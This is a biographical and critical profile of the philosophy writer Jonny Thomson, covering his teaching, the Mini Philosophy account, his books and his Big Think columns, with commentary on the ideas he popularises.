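# Jonny Thomson, philosophy teacher, Big Think writer and creator of Mini Philosophy

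## How did Jonny Thomson go from teaching in Oxford to running Mini Philosophy?

Jonny Thomson is a British writer of popular philosophy and the founder of Mini Philosophy, a social media account that explains philosophers' ideas in short posts and videos. He taught philosophy in Oxford for more than a decade. He now writes full-time and has a column at Big Think, an online publisher of articles and video interviews. He has published three books, starting with *Mini Philosophy* (2021). Penguin is due to publish his fourth, *The Art of Enough*, in 2027.

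### A schoolteacher in Oxford

Thomson seems to have taught philosophy at a school in Oxford rather than at the university. In a long video interview, Big Think's *Love, sex, and happiness, explained by philosophy*, he recalled that "when I was a teacher at school", students would come up to him after lessons and tell him, "Sir, I found that really useful." British schoolchildren call male teachers "Sir". Neither Big Think nor his publishers name the school. The phrase "taught philosophy in Oxford" recurs in his biographies, including Penguin's *Jonny Thomson*, and readers may easily take it to mean the university. Ajaz (2024), in *How Jonny Thomson became a modern legend talking about philosophy*, a profile for the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times, called him "a teacher at Oxford".

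They also leave out where he studied and what degree he took. He evidently studied philosophy at university, because he tells comic stories about it. He told Big Think that one lecturer spent half an hour taking his glasses off and putting them back on, marvelling that the world depends on two tiny lenses. The same year, Thomson had to write 2,500 words on the law of identity, the principle that each thing is identical with itself, for a formal logic course. He said some people enjoy this kind of work the way others enjoy a Sudoku, but he thinks philosophy is at its best when it deals with ethics, religion and the conduct of ordinary life.

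His interest in philosophy began earlier, and he credits his parents and one schoolteacher. He gave the fullest account in March 2021 to Jack Maden, founder of the website Philosophy Break, in *Why You Should Care About Philosophy* (Maden, 2021). His parents are both psychologists, and he said his father taught him to love reading and his mother taught him that asking questions is fun. Then a teacher at school showed him how good philosophy could be, "in exactly the right way, at exactly the right time". He suspects he first opened the primary texts only to impress that teacher.

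Thomson told Big Think a less flattering story about his mother's influence. One day in the early 1990s, he came home from school in a bad mood, and his mother, a therapist, told him to choose his mood. He found this infuriating. He only later recognised the advice as cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that trains people to examine their thoughts before acting on them. He also connected it with the Stoics, ancient philosophers who taught that people control their judgements and little else.

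### Curiosity and the magpie

Thomson's definition of philosophy is unusually loose for someone who taught the subject. The Greek roots of the word mean "love of wisdom", but he told Maden that "curiosity" is a better modern term, because philosophy became a separate discipline only in the last few centuries. Science was once called "natural philosophy", and the early philosophers were just as well known for their biology, history or politics.

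Thomson illustrated the point with a story from Mary Midgley, the English moral philosopher. When she was growing up, people described one man as "philosophical", and she learned what they meant from something he did. He was at work when the wind caught an elm tree, which was plainly going to fall. He had to know which way it would come down, so he couldn't go back to his job and sat watching it instead. Thomson sees in this the wish to know something for its own sake.

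The story captures a temperament well, but it is a poor guide to what philosophers do with it. Anyone can find out which way an elm will fall by watching it, but watching won't show whether people have free will or owe anything to strangers, so philosophers have to argue about those questions. Thomson conceded that his definition was "pretty broad", though it suits a teacher whose main difficulty is getting people to start. His answer to anyone who finds philosophy boring or outdated was "fair enough", and he advised them to try again in a month or ten years. He couldn't get on with Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, when he read her at school, but by 2021 she was his favourite philosopher to read.

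In the same interview he called himself a "philosophical magpie", after the bird that supposedly collects shiny objects. He said he never stays with one philosopher long enough to settle there, as some readers do when they find one who answers their questions. He agrees with Montaigne on one matter and Nietzsche on another, reads Descartes in the morning and Lao Tzu at night, and recommends Aristotle to some friends and Kierkegaard to others.

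A reader who picks up philosophers' conclusions this way, without the premises they depend on, can end up holding two that contradict each other. Thomson's later answer, or something close to one, is that a wide view shows patterns that a close reading hides. He described the history of philosophy to Big Think as a heat map on which certain themes stand out across traditions that disagree about nearly everything in detail. Collecting separate ideas also suits Instagram, the medium he chose, because a post has room for about one. *The Art of Enough* departs from this habit by keeping to a single school, the Epicureans, who held that the good life is one of lasting pleasure without fear or pain.

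### From lesson notes to Instagram

According to Ajaz, Thomson decided one day to break up his teaching notes and share them as Instagram posts. An early author biography, Porchlight's *About Jonny Thomson*, traces the account and its website to conversations with his students and to "a somewhat masochistic obsession with reading dense philosophical works". The two versions are compatible, since the notes supplied the text and the students presumably showed him which parts were interesting. He also wrote a blog, nominally about philosophy, that covered linguistics, the origins of life and the paradoxes of time travel.

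Thomson has not given an exact starting date for Mini Philosophy. In the video interview he said that he began it "about seven years ago", and Big Think released the podcast version on 10 May 2025, which would put the start around 2018. But he introduced himself there as the author of two books, and his third had come out in August 2024, so he may have recorded the interview some time before its release. In that case, he would have started around 2017.

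Thomson ran Mini Philosophy anonymously for roughly the first three years. "I was anonymous for a very long time," he told Ajaz, adding that he stepped forward when his book came out and that things shifted for him then. He must have done so slightly before publication, because Maden named him as the person behind the page in March 2021, when the book was still on its way.

Thomson had started with still posts, but the format changed at about the same time. Instagram introduced Reels, its short-video feature, in 2020, and he began making brief videos that tied a philosophical concept to daily life, along with posts that asked his followers a question, such as when they had been loneliest. He has since explained why he uses the short form on *How to Make a Leader*, a Big Think+ podcast for people who run workplace training. The episode covers how to capture attention in 90 seconds, and he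 treats "microlearning", teaching in very small units, as a way to spark curiosity and lead people to something deeper. On that view, a video that leaves out most of Kant can still succeed if some viewers go on to look for the rest. The number who do is unknown, and follower counts don't measure it.

All this began as a sideline. Maden described Thomson as still teaching in March 2021, and an undated biography, Freethink's *Jonny Thomson*, also has him teaching and names his first book. He had stopped by October 2024, when he spoke to Ajaz about teaching in the past tense. An older Big Think biography says he had already turned to full-time writing. It mentions his second book, from 2023, but not his third, so it probably dates from before August 2024. He therefore probably left the classroom between the spring of 2021 and the summer of 2024, after the account had become well established.

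### How large the audience is

Published figures for his following range from under 300,000 to more than two million, mostly because they cover different platforms. Ajaz reported almost 300,000 Instagram followers in October 2024. His current Big Think biography, *Jonny Thomson*, describes Mini Philosophy as "a social network of around two million" across all platforms, and the notes to the Big Think+ podcast put it at over two million. Neither page breaks the number down.

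An independent count from 2026 falls between them. On 31 August that year, CreatorDB's *Philosophyminis* (2026) listed 1,207,879 followers on Instagram and 471,600 on TikTok, or about 1.68 million together. CreatorDB is a commercial tracker, and its written profile of Thomson carelessly names YouTube as his main platform, which its own table contradicts. But the table gives precise numbers for named platforms on a stated day. He also has a Facebook page, according to Hachette UK's *Jonny Thomson*, and a newsletter with Big Think. Those could plausibly account for most of the remaining 300,000 or so.

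Thomson's Instagram following roughly quadrupled in under two years, well after he had given up teaching, so he had a far smaller audience when he left the classroom than he has now. Big Think's figure of "two million minds" overstates the number of people who follow him, because it counts twice anyone who follows him on both Instagram and TikTok.

### Social media as conversation

Thomson thinks social media is mostly a good thing, "as most technologies are", but that its effect depends on how people use it. He gave Ajaz two invented examples. Ron has just lost his wife and sits at home looking at photographs of his grandchildren, which nobody would object to. Becky is fifteen and anorexic, and looks at pictures of very thin people who tell her to eat less, which is plainly harmful. Thomson believes that most reasonably well-informed people know when they are using social media badly, for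 instance at two in the morning when they should be asleep.

That last step is the weak point. People who know a habit is bad often still can't stop, and Becky is the least likely to be helped by knowing. Users also don't fully control what they see. Thomson is aware of this. When he appeared on *Episode 52* (2026) of Education Matters, a podcast on schooling, one segment covered why controversial or taboo subjects do poorly under the algorithm, the software that ranks posts. Even if its members behave well, a forum is of limited use for philosophy when awkward topics are hard to find there.

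Thomson also argues that social media can do what philosophy did at its beginnings. "Plato hated books," he told Ajaz. He said Plato saw a book as a monologue and therefore as the end of philosophy, which depended on challenge and reply. He compared social media to Persepolis or Rome, where people from many places met and their ideas collided. He linked this to Hegel's thesis, antithesis and synthesis, a formula Hegel rarely used.

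Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus* supports about half of the remark. In it, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that people will instead rely on external marks, neglect their memories, and seem wise without being so. Socrates then adds his own complaint that written words are like painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A text always repeats the same thing, reaches suitable and unsuitable readers alike, and can't defend itself when its author is absent. Thomson's contrast between monologue and dialogue fairly summarizes that complaint.

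"Hated" is too strong, though. Socrates says earlier in the same dialogue that writing is shameful only when done badly, and he later allows that a person with knowledge may write for amusement and to store up reminders for old age. He is also a character in a work that Plato chose to write, in a form that imitates conversation. Thomson told Maden that beginners should read Plato's *Republic*, which he called "pretty much cover to cover gold".

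The argument of the *Phaedrus* also counts against social media to some extent. Socrates prefers living speech between a teacher and a learner whom the teacher has chosen, and a video that goes out to a million accounts looks more like a text that circulates among strangers. But the author of a video can answer people in the comments. Thomson told Ajaz that he tries to reply to everyone, though he had a quarter of his present Instagram following at the time.

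Thomson estimates that 99% of the people who write to him are "generous and lovely". The exceptions were often Big Think readers who were annoyed by an article and looked up his Instagram account to tell him so. When he answered politely, most of them quickly softened and apologised. He thinks they had pictured a faceless organisation and were startled to find a person. Other followers write about their own lives, as one did about a grandmother who had died with Alzheimer's disease. Thomson recognised this from school, where serious discussion of ideas also led people to open up.

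He has less patience with abuse. "I'm very block-happy," he said, though he wondered at first whether this betrayed his belief in free speech. He decided it didn't, because he had built the platform and didn't owe anyone the use of it to attack him or others. A better defence is that a blocked user loses access only to one man's comments section and can still speak elsewhere.

### The British Philosophical Association

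In 2025 Thomson joined the board of the British Philosophical Association, the charity that promotes the teaching and study of philosophy in the United Kingdom. The Charity Commission's *Trustees British Philosophical Association* lists a Jonathan Edmund Scott Thomson, appointed on 13 May 2025. It doesn't give his profession, but Penguin says the writer is on the association's executive board, so he is almost certainly the same man.

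The post carries legal responsibility for running the charity. The British Philosophical Association's committee list gives a university affiliation for twelve of the fifteen trustees. The other three are Thomson, Robert Penney, who chairs the Association of Philosophy Teachers, and the writer and broadcaster Julian Baggini. The BPA's stated aim covers philosophy "within higher education and also within the wider community", and Thomson has spent his career in the second of these.

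## What are Thomson's books about, and how do they explain ideas?

Thomson's three published books are collections of very short chapters, each about one idea. *Mini Philosophy* (2021) covers philosophers' ideas, *Mini Big Ideas* (2023) covers inventions and beliefs that changed history, and *Mini Psychology* (2024) covers the human mind. All three came from Wildfire, an imprint of the London publisher Headline.

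### Two pages for each idea

Hachette, which owns Headline, released *Mini Philosophy: A Small Book of Big Ideas* on 5 August 2021. Hachette's catalogue entry for the audiobook lists "150 bite-sized insights". The German edition, published by Diogenes, has 134, so either Diogenes cut some or the 150 is rounded up.

Thomson gives each idea in *Mini Philosophy* two pages and illustrates the book with his own pictograms. He sorts the entries into ten parts, which in the German edition run from ethics to politics and economics. The book covers most of the famous European thinkers, with five entries each for Kant and Aristotle. It also includes the ninth-century Arab philosopher Al-Kindi on first causes, Ibn Khaldun on the rise and fall of empires, and Sophie de Grouchy on parental love. Two film villains have entries as well. The Joker represents nihilism, and Thanos, who kills half of all living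 things to save resources, represents eco-terrorism.

Thomson usually starts from something the reader already knows. The publisher, Headline, advertises "Sun Tzu's strategy for winning at board games", and Sun Tzu appears in the part on everyday philosophy, just after Thoreau on going for walks. Board games are more familiar to most readers than commanding an army, and much of the advice in *The Art of War* applies to them, since players also benefit from hiding their intentions, studying their opponents and choosing where to fight.

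The reasons behind Sun Tzu's advice apply less well to board games. He treats war as a matter of life and death for the state, warns that no country has ever profited from a long war, and ranks winning without a battle above winning a hundred battles. In a board game nothing is at stake, and a player who avoids every fight misses the fun. Readers who meet Sun Tzu this way learn his tactics but may not notice how strongly he warns against fighting at all.

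The same blurb summarizes Simone de Beauvoir more accurately. It says she believed that "the mothering instinct is a myth", and she did write in *The Second Sex* (1949) that no such instinct exists. She reasoned that a mother's attitude depends on her whole situation and on how she responds to it. Two pages are easily enough for that explanation, but not for the many cases she used to support it.

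With Hume, the everyday example risks obscuring the argument. One entry pairs him with black swans, the standard illustration of how a rule can fail. Europeans had seen only white swans and assumed that all swans were white, then found black ones in Australia. This shows only that a generalisation can turn out false. Hume, whose own examples were bread and the sunrise, made a stronger point. He argued that past experience gives no reason to expect anything about the future unless one already assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the very thing in question. This circularity is the more interesting part of the problem, and a reader who remembers only the swans will miss it.

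### A fair hearing

Shortly before publication, Thomson told Maden that he gave every thinker "as fair a hearing as possible" and wanted to present ideas as their authors held them, not as critics often describe them. He also promised "pretty awful jokes" and flippant asides, and hoped that readers would say "oh, that's pretty cool" as often as "that's so true!" He called the book a tasting menu, from which people could go on to whatever they liked.

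The order of the entries helps him keep the promise. Ayn Rand on egoism comes immediately before Auguste Comte on altruism. William Paley, who argued that the world's design implies a designer as a watch implies a watchmaker, comes just before Hume on the problem of evil. Edmund Burke defends the wisdom of ancestors, and two pages later Thomas Paine defends revolution. A reader who goes straight through soon meets the opposing case without having to look for it.

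The format works less well for philosophers who built systems. Kant's categorical imperative, the command to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow, has one entry. His rule against treating people merely as means has another, ten pages later, after Rand, Comte, Peter Abelard and Peter Singer. Kant thought these were two statements of the same law, and much of the difficulty and interest of his ethics lies in seeing how that could be true. His views on beauty, knowledge and world peace are in three other parts of the book. Thomson can be fair to each of these five ideas and still leave out the connections between them, which Kant cared about most.

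Jokes can also be unfair to the ideas being explained. An entry on the philosopher of mind David Chalmers has a title that translates as "Chalmers and the thoughts of pencils". It presumably concerns panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Panpsychists usually attribute some very simple experience to fundamental particles, and they needn't hold that a pencil has a mind, let alone that it thinks. The title is funny and easy to remember, but it repeats a caricature that panpsychists often have to correct, and the entry has only two pages in which to correct it.

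Thomson didn't intend *Mini Philosophy* to stand alone. When Maden asked for three recommendations for beginners, he suggested one book to ease people in, one to excite them and one classic. For the first, he chose Nigel Warburton's *A Little History of Philosophy*, which he had finished in a day or two. *Mini Philosophy* is also a book to ease people in, so it can reasonably leave out the structure of Kant's system as long as readers go on to other books.

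### From philosophers to inventions and experiments

*Mini Big Ideas: A Little Book of Big Innovations*, published on 31 August 2023, applies the same format to a wider range of subjects. Headline describes it as the stories behind 150 concepts from science, politics, society, religion and technology. The blurb of the Polish edition, which Bookbot reproduces, mentions relativity, fascism, money, antibiotics and music. It distinguishes ideas that surprised contemporaries, such as Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun, from those that developed over generations, such as marriage and keeping livestock.

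Treating a subject like marriage fairly is different from treating Hume fairly, because anyone can check a summary of Hume against his books, but marriage has no original text to check against. A two-page entry on marriage has to be a short history, and short histories tend to credit one person with the work of many. For example, saying that Gutenberg invented printing is brief but wrong. Printers in China and Korea used movable type centuries before he did, and his achievement was a system of casting metal type and pressing it that made books cheap in Europe.

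Thomson's third book, *Mini Psychology: A Small Book About Our Big Brains*, covers his parents' profession. It came out on 20 August 2024 and has 304 pages, according to Schweitzer Online's *Mini Psychology*, a German bookseller's listing. The publisher's description, Hachette's *Mini Psychology*, includes questions about whether personality traits can predict crime, why some people resist change, and what pigeons reveal about superstition. It describes the book as concentrating on "the curious stories behind the abstract theories".

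The pigeons are almost certainly those of B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist. In 1948 he put hungry pigeons in a cage where food arrived at regular intervals whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a habit, such as turning in circles or thrusting their heads into a corner. Skinner concluded that each bird had happened to be making that movement when food arrived, and kept repeating it as though it produced the food. He compared them to bowlers who twist their arms after letting go of the ball.

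It is a wonderful story, but later evidence has weakened the theory attached to it. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and watched the birds more closely. Nearly all the pigeons pecked as feeding time approached, which looks more like a natural response to expected food than superstitions particular to each bird.

So the method that works for philosophy needs more care in psychology. Plato's story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible only raises a question about why people behave justly, so it doesn't matter that no such ring exists. But Skinner's story is the evidence for his idea, and if a later experiment undermines it, a reader who remembers only the dancing pigeons has learned something false. Thomson had already faced this problem in *Mini Philosophy*, which includes an entry on Philip Zimbardo and the origin of evil. In Zimbardo's Stanford prison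 experiment, students who played guards mistreated students who played prisoners, and critics later showed from the records that the experimenters had coached the guards.

### Endorsements, sales and translations

The praise that Headline lists under "Reviews" for these books comes from endorsements. *Mini Philosophy* has four, from the novelist David Mitchell, the philosopher Julian Baggini, Mick Brown and Eleanor Gordon-Smith, according to the bookshop Smeikal Books' page for the book. Years before he and Thomson were fellow trustees, Baggini wrote, "If this doesn't light your philosophical fuse, you don't have one."

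Endorsements are meant to help sell a book, so this praise is weak evidence of its quality. Headline also reuses endorsements. Before *Mini Psychology* came out, Headline advertised it with Mitchell's "Engaging, smart and wise", which he had written about *Mini Philosophy*, and with praise from Richard Fisher and Jérémie Harris for *Mini Big Ideas*. This made it look as if all three had praised *Mini Psychology*. Later publicity included endorsements of *Mini Psychology* itself, from Stephanie Harrison and Professor Geoff Beattie.

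Readers, who have nothing to sell, rate the first book 4.1 out of 5 on Bookbot's *Mini Philosophy* page, apparently from 1,182 ratings, and the second only 3.55 on Bookbot's *Mini Big Ideas* page. The third has 4.02 from 122 Goodreads ratings, as shown on BookHero's *Mini Psychology* page. Small gaps between these scores mean nothing, because they come from different sites and people who rate a book have usually chosen to read it. The lower score for *Mini Big Ideas* may be real, and it would fit a book that tries to cover subjects as different as relativity and marriage in the same number of pages each.

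Penguin and Hachette both call *Mini Philosophy* an "award-winning, international bestseller", but neither names the award or the bestseller list. Big Think now calls Thomson himself "the award-winning, bestselling author of three books", also without naming a prize. Publishers usually name the prizes their books win. "Bestseller" has no fixed meaning, and can refer to one week's sales in one category at one online shop. Both descriptions may well be accurate, but for now they are promotional claims without supporting details.

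The translations are better evidence of success, because a foreign publisher has to pay for the rights and for a translator. Hachette and Penguin say that *Mini Philosophy* has appeared in twenty languages, while Big Think says that the three books together have appeared in 22. Both figures can be right. If both are up to date, the two later books have appeared in only two languages that the first has not. But *Mini Philosophy* may also have gained a language or two since Hachette wrote its biography of Thomson, and Penguin may have copied the old number.

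### The turn to Epicurus

Bodley Head, a Penguin imprint, will publish Thomson's fourth book, *The Art of Enough*, in the United Kingdom, and Henry Holt will publish it in the United States. German booksellers list both editions for 27 April 2027, but Penguin gives only the year. Public information about the book comes from its publishers and from the novelist Matt Haig, who writes in his endorsement that "there is no dumbing down".

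*Mini Philosophy* has two pages on Epicurus and four on the Stoics. One Stoic entry is about looking at one's life from a distance, and the other is about choosing one's reactions, which is much what Thomson's mother had told him to do. Thomson, a self-described magpie, now plans to devote at least 208 pages to Epicurus. In a survey he could set Rand beside Comte and let readers choose, but to recommend a way of life he has to show that it is better than the alternatives.

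According to Penguin, Thomson takes "the ancient four-part Epicurean remedy" as his framework. This is the *tetrapharmakos*, a name that Greek doctors used for an ointment of four ingredients. Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BC, preserved it in a papyrus found at Herculaneum, and it runs roughly as follows:

- Do not fear the gods.
- Do not fear death.
- What is good is easy to get.
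- What is terrible is easy to endure.

Epicurus had an argument for each line. The gods are perfectly happy, so they have no reason to be angry or interfere. Death ends all sensation, and what people can't feel can't be bad for them. The body needs little, and simple food removes hunger as well as a banquet does. He also thought that severe pain is short and that lasting pain leaves room for pleasure. This last claim is the hardest to believe, and anyone with a long and painful illness could refute it.

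The word "enough" in the third line rests on a distinction between kinds of desire. The Guardian Weekly's *The glee club*, a review of Emily Austin's book on Epicurus, explains that necessary desires are easy to satisfy for anyone who lives in a stable, supportive community. Fine food and sex are worth enjoying when the chance arises but not worth pursuing. Wealth, power and fame are "corrosive" because there is always more to be had, so a person who wants them can never have enough.

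Epicurus recommended wanting less, though Penguin says this is "not a book about wanting less". In a letter that Seneca quotes, Epicurus advises a friend who wants to make a young man called Pythocles rich to reduce the young man's desires rather than add to his money. Penguin may mean that readers needn't give up pleasure, which is true. But someone who wants to be famous will have to want less to get the comfort that Epicurus offers.

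John Sellars based an earlier popular introduction, Penguin's *The Fourfold Remedy*, on the same remedy that Thomson discusses. It describes the goal as tranquillity, whereas "Epicurean" now suggests fine dining. Mick Brown was using the modern sense when he called *Mini Philosophy* "an Epicurean delight".

### The quarrel with Stoicism

Penguin presents the book as a corrective to Stoicism. In its description, the publisher says people are exhausted because there is always more to achieve, and that their quest for optimisation "has found an ally in Stoicism, a philosophy of self-mastery and productivity". It says this leads to loneliness and burnout, and that people need a way to savour life rather than another way to endure it. Henry Holt makes the same case but calls Stoicism a philosophy of "self-mastery and endurance", and stresses introspection, close friendship and commitment as the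 Epicurean cure.

The American wording is fairer, because productivity was never a Stoic aim. The ancient Stoics held that virtue is the only real good. Money, status and success were "indifferents", things people may reasonably prefer but don't need to live well. To a Stoic, an executive who reads Marcus Aurelius to get more done has mistaken an indifferent for the good. Seneca wrote an essay, *On the Shortness of Life*, against people who waste their years being busy.

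A Stoic could also answer the charge of loneliness. Marcus Aurelius told himself that people are made to work together, like hands or rows of teeth. A summary of Stoicism attached to one of Thomson's Big Think articles says "we should change what we can, endure what we must", and gives the company we keep as an example of something to change. An Epicurean can't easily object to endurance either, because the fourth line of the remedy is a promise about it.

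Stoicism and Epicureanism are similar enough that some writers sell one as a substitute for the other. The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *Epicurus and the Art of Happiness*, a 2025 book by Peter Worley and Alexandra Konoplyanik, calls Epicureanism "a more fun way of getting the same results". Thomson's publishers need a sharper contrast, and the best one available is over what makes a life good. Epicurus thought it was pleasure, and that virtue matters because nobody can live pleasantly without it. A Stoic would ask what happens when virtue and pleasure conflict, for instance when someone will lose their job if they are honest and nobody would ever discover the lie. Epicurus replied that wrongdoers can never be sure of escaping discovery, so they never have peace of mind. His argument makes honesty depend on the fear of being caught, which some liars don't feel.

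The Epicurean has the stronger case about loss. Epictetus, a Stoic teacher and former slave, advised parents kissing a child to remind themselves that the child was mortal, so that they wouldn't be overwhelmed if it died. Many readers find this chilling. According to The Guardian Weekly, Austin's Epicurus accepts that circumstances can make a life intolerable, which is closer to what bereaved people report. But that view is hard to reconcile with the Epicurean remedy, which calls terrible things easy to endure.

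## What does Thomson write for Big Think?

Victoria Montgomery Brown and Peter Hopkins founded Big Think in 2007. Mind Matters' *Why Don’t Robots Have Rights?* (2022) dates Thomson's Big Think article on the moral status of robots to 31 October 2022. He had probably started writing for the site earlier, because his archive there includes a piece on whether the young deserve compensation for the Covid lockdowns. In a note under the robots article, Big Think said he was still teaching in Oxford, so he seems to have stopped teaching after the autumn of 2022.

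### From staff writer to columnist

Big Think used to call Thomson a staff writer who covered philosophy, theology, psychology and other subjects "when he dares step out of his lane". He has written about other subjects fairly often, including the referees at gladiator fights, the Edinburgh corpse dealers Burke and Hare, and the long decline of the dinosaurs before the asteroid. Freethink, a science and technology site that reprints some of his work, also ran his history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

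Big Think now calls Thomson a columnist, though he still introduced himself as "the staff writer" in the video interview it released in May 2025. Columnists have a regular place and more freedom to choose subjects than staff writers, who usually take assignments. The new title suits his recent work, which keeps much closer to philosophy, religion and psychology than before.

Some of his articles are for people at work. He has interviewed the chief executive of a technology company about adapting to change, and recommended Voltaire's *Candide* as a cure for empty optimism in the office. Another piece uses Schopenhauer and Freud to help teams with "prickly" collaborations. Big Think illustrated it with a porcupine, evidently a reference to Schopenhauer's parable, which Freud later quoted. In the parable, porcupines huddle together for warmth on a cold day, prick one another, move apart, and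 finally settle at a distance they can all bear. Schopenhauer compared that distance to good manners, which is sensible advice for colleagues, though he added that anyone with enough warmth of their own will prefer to stay away from society.

### One concept at a time

Many of Thomson's articles explain one concept, much as his books do. He has covered Parkinson's law, the rule that work expands to fill the time available, and G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it there. His article introducing the Buddhist term *saṃvega* probably dates from mid-2025, because Big Think lists it among pieces on Robert Macfarlane and Rutger Bregman, who both published books that May.

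In Buddhism, *saṃvega* is the shock of seeing that ordinary life is futile, along with an urgent wish to find a way out. This is harsher than the subheading's suggestion that readers might be feeling *saṃvega* if they sense they are "missing out on something bigger". In the traditional story, the young Siddhartha felt it when he left his palace and saw an old man, a sick man and a corpse. Unlike someone who feels left out of other people's success and wants what they have, Siddhartha already had wealth and comfort and realised that they couldn't protect him.

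Another of these articles is about the 37% rule from mathematics. Suppose someone must choose one flat from a hundred, sees them in random order, and cannot go back to one after turning it down. The best strategy is to reject the first 37, then take the next one that is better than all of them. If *x* is the share of flats rejected at the start, the chance of getting the best flat is roughly −*x* ln *x*. This chance is highest, at about 37%, when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

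So the rule fails more often than it works. If the best flat was among the first 37, the searcher goes through all the others and has to take the last one. The rule also assumes that only the best option will do, although most people would happily live in the second-best flat. Thomson's subheading recommends balancing exploring and exploiting for "any tough decision", which is reasonable general advice, but the 37% figure applies only to a much narrower problem.

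### Everyday Philosophy

Readers send in the questions for Everyday Philosophy. According to Big Think's *Everyday Philosophy* page, they should use fewer than 100 words, and real situations are preferable to hypothetical ones. Nicole, for example, wanted to know whether she could simply stop replying to someone she was dating. Irene was on a bus with her young children when two men got on swearing, and wondered whether to say something. Nina had a friend who believed that vaccines cause autism. For a reader who had lost confidence after joining a team, Thomson turned to Albert Camus and the American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan. (Nigel Warburton's newspaper column has the same name but no connection with the series.)

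The format suits Thomson's view that philosophy is best when it deals with how people live. It also has the usual weakness of advice columns, in that only one side gets to speak. Nicole's date and the men on the bus might have given quite different accounts.

In one column, probably from around the end of 2024, Thomson considers whether *The Shawshank Redemption* is no better than *Sausage Party* if beauty is subjective. *Shawshank* is a 1994 prison drama that many people count among their favourite films, while *Sausage Party* is an obscene 2016 cartoon about supermarket food that discovers shoppers eat it.

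The question relies on the argument that beauty depends on how viewers respond, and no viewer's response is more correct than another's, so nobody can truthfully say that one film is better than another. The argument is weak because beauty could depend on viewers' responses without all responses being equally correct. Whether a joke is funny also depends on people laughing, yet most people think some people have a better sense of humour than others.

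In a subheading, Thomson asks whether *Sausage Party* will "survive the test of time". David Hume gave the classic defence of that test in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume agreed that beauty exists in the mind and not in the object, but he thought some people judge better because they notice more, have more practice, compare more works and put prejudice aside. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other of iron, and everybody laughs at them until the barrel is empty and a key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

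Time helps because it removes distractions. A new work may owe its success to fashion or to its maker's friends, but neither could explain why people still admired Homer after two thousand years. *Shawshank*, for example, lost money in cinemas and found its audience later, on video and television, while *Sausage Party* was a hit straight away. Anyone who judged the two films by their opening months would have preferred *Sausage Party*.

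One of Hume's own examples shows why the test is less reliable than it sounds. He thought ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. People still read Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, but few now read Addison for pleasure. Either Hume was wrong about a case he considered obvious, or the worse writer has lasted better. Survival also depends on what schools teach and what publishers keep in print, and it is no help in judging a film that is only a few years old.

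Kant offers a way to answer the question without waiting. He distinguished between liking something and finding it beautiful. Someone who says they like a wine speaks only for themselves, but someone who calls a painting beautiful expects others to agree. A viewer can therefore enjoy *Sausage Party* more and think *Shawshank* is the better film without contradiction. The distinction explains what the viewer is claiming, but not how to prove it to someone who disagrees.

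### Interviews

Interviews have become a large part of Thomson's work. He spoke to the mythologist Martin Shaw, probably in early 2025, about persona, presence and how to spend a finite life. His interview with the nature writer Robert Macfarlane, about getting to know local rivers again, probably appeared around May 2025, when Macfarlane published *Is a River Alive?*. Thomson's archive also lists a conversation with the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom about how people could find fulfilment in a world where nobody lacked anything.

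Thomson also interviewed Ryan Holiday, probably in late 2025, when Holiday had a new book on wisdom. They discussed why wisdom takes failure, experiment and the courage to admit mistakes. Holiday has done more than anyone to popularize Stoicism with a modern audience, and Thomson's own publishers now blame that philosophy for burnout. Holiday's account of wisdom also doesn't fit their description of Stoicism as complete self-mastery very well, because it leaves room for failure.

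Being generous to an interviewee's ideas makes for a good philosophical interview, but it is riskier in science. One article presents the biologist Rupert Sheldrake's view that the current scientific paradigm is too rigid to absorb new data and too narrow to explain the world. Sheldrake is best known for "morphic resonance", the idea that living things inherit habits from earlier members of their species through a kind of memory in nature. Most biologists reject it for lack of evidence. Readers need to know how Sheldrake's theory fared in tests to judge it, whereas they can judge Plato's theory of love by thinking about it.

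### The Mini Philosophy section and newsletter

Big Think had given Mini Philosophy its own section by about February 2025, when the newest piece on the page was an interview with the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The section contains essays and interviews, including several Everyday Philosophy columns. Big Think invites the section's readers to subscribe to the newsletter for exclusive interviews and to join a "vibrant and supportive Mini Community".

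The newsletter is on Substack, where writers can charge for some posts and give others away. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists Thomson and Big Think as joint authors. It counted 197 issues at about the beginning of March 2026 and described the newsletter as twice-weekly. At that rate, it would have started in the spring of 2024. But Thomson had published four posts in the latest week or so. If that was his usual pace, he could have started as late as the beginning of 2025, which is also when the section first appears.

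Two of those four posts were for paying subscribers. One of these was a review of the month's philosophy that covered whether a person is guilty because their name appears in the Epstein files, the records of the investigations into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The other two posts, on what folktales teach about growing wise and how to talk like a philosopher, were free, which can attract new readers.

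A newsletter also makes Thomson less dependent on the algorithms that determine who sees his videos, because an email goes to everyone on the list even if its subject is awkward. But the paywall keeps out some readers, and Thomson told Big Think that his aim had been to "teach philosophy to everybody".

In the 2025 video interview, Thomson answered questions instead of asking them. Big Think's podcast version lasts 45 minutes and begins with happiness. He spends about eleven minutes on its "three pillars" and how to apply them, then three minutes on true love and just over a minute and a half on whether there is right and wrong.

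Thomson writes that, for Plato, sex is not true love in itself but can lead to a union in which one sees "behind the flesh". This is close to Plato's *Symposium*, where the priestess Diotima describes love as a ladder. The lover starts with one beautiful body, moves on to all beautiful bodies, then to souls, laws and knowledge, and finally sees beauty itself. Thomson's kinder version ends in union with a particular person, whereas Diotima's lover leaves particular people behind. Gregory Vlastos, an American scholar of Plato, thought leaving them behind was the main fault in Plato's theory. On his reading, Plato's lovers value people only for their good qualities, so anyone with the same qualities would do as well.

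### Robots, pain and moss

Thomson has written about artificial intelligence several times. In one article, reproduced in Freethink's *People destroyed printing presses out of fear*, he compares fear of AI with early fear of the printing press. People then also worried about jobs and false information, and some destroyed machines and drove booksellers out of town. He writes that most people hate change, and that new technologies regularly attract sneering and predictions of the end of civilisation.

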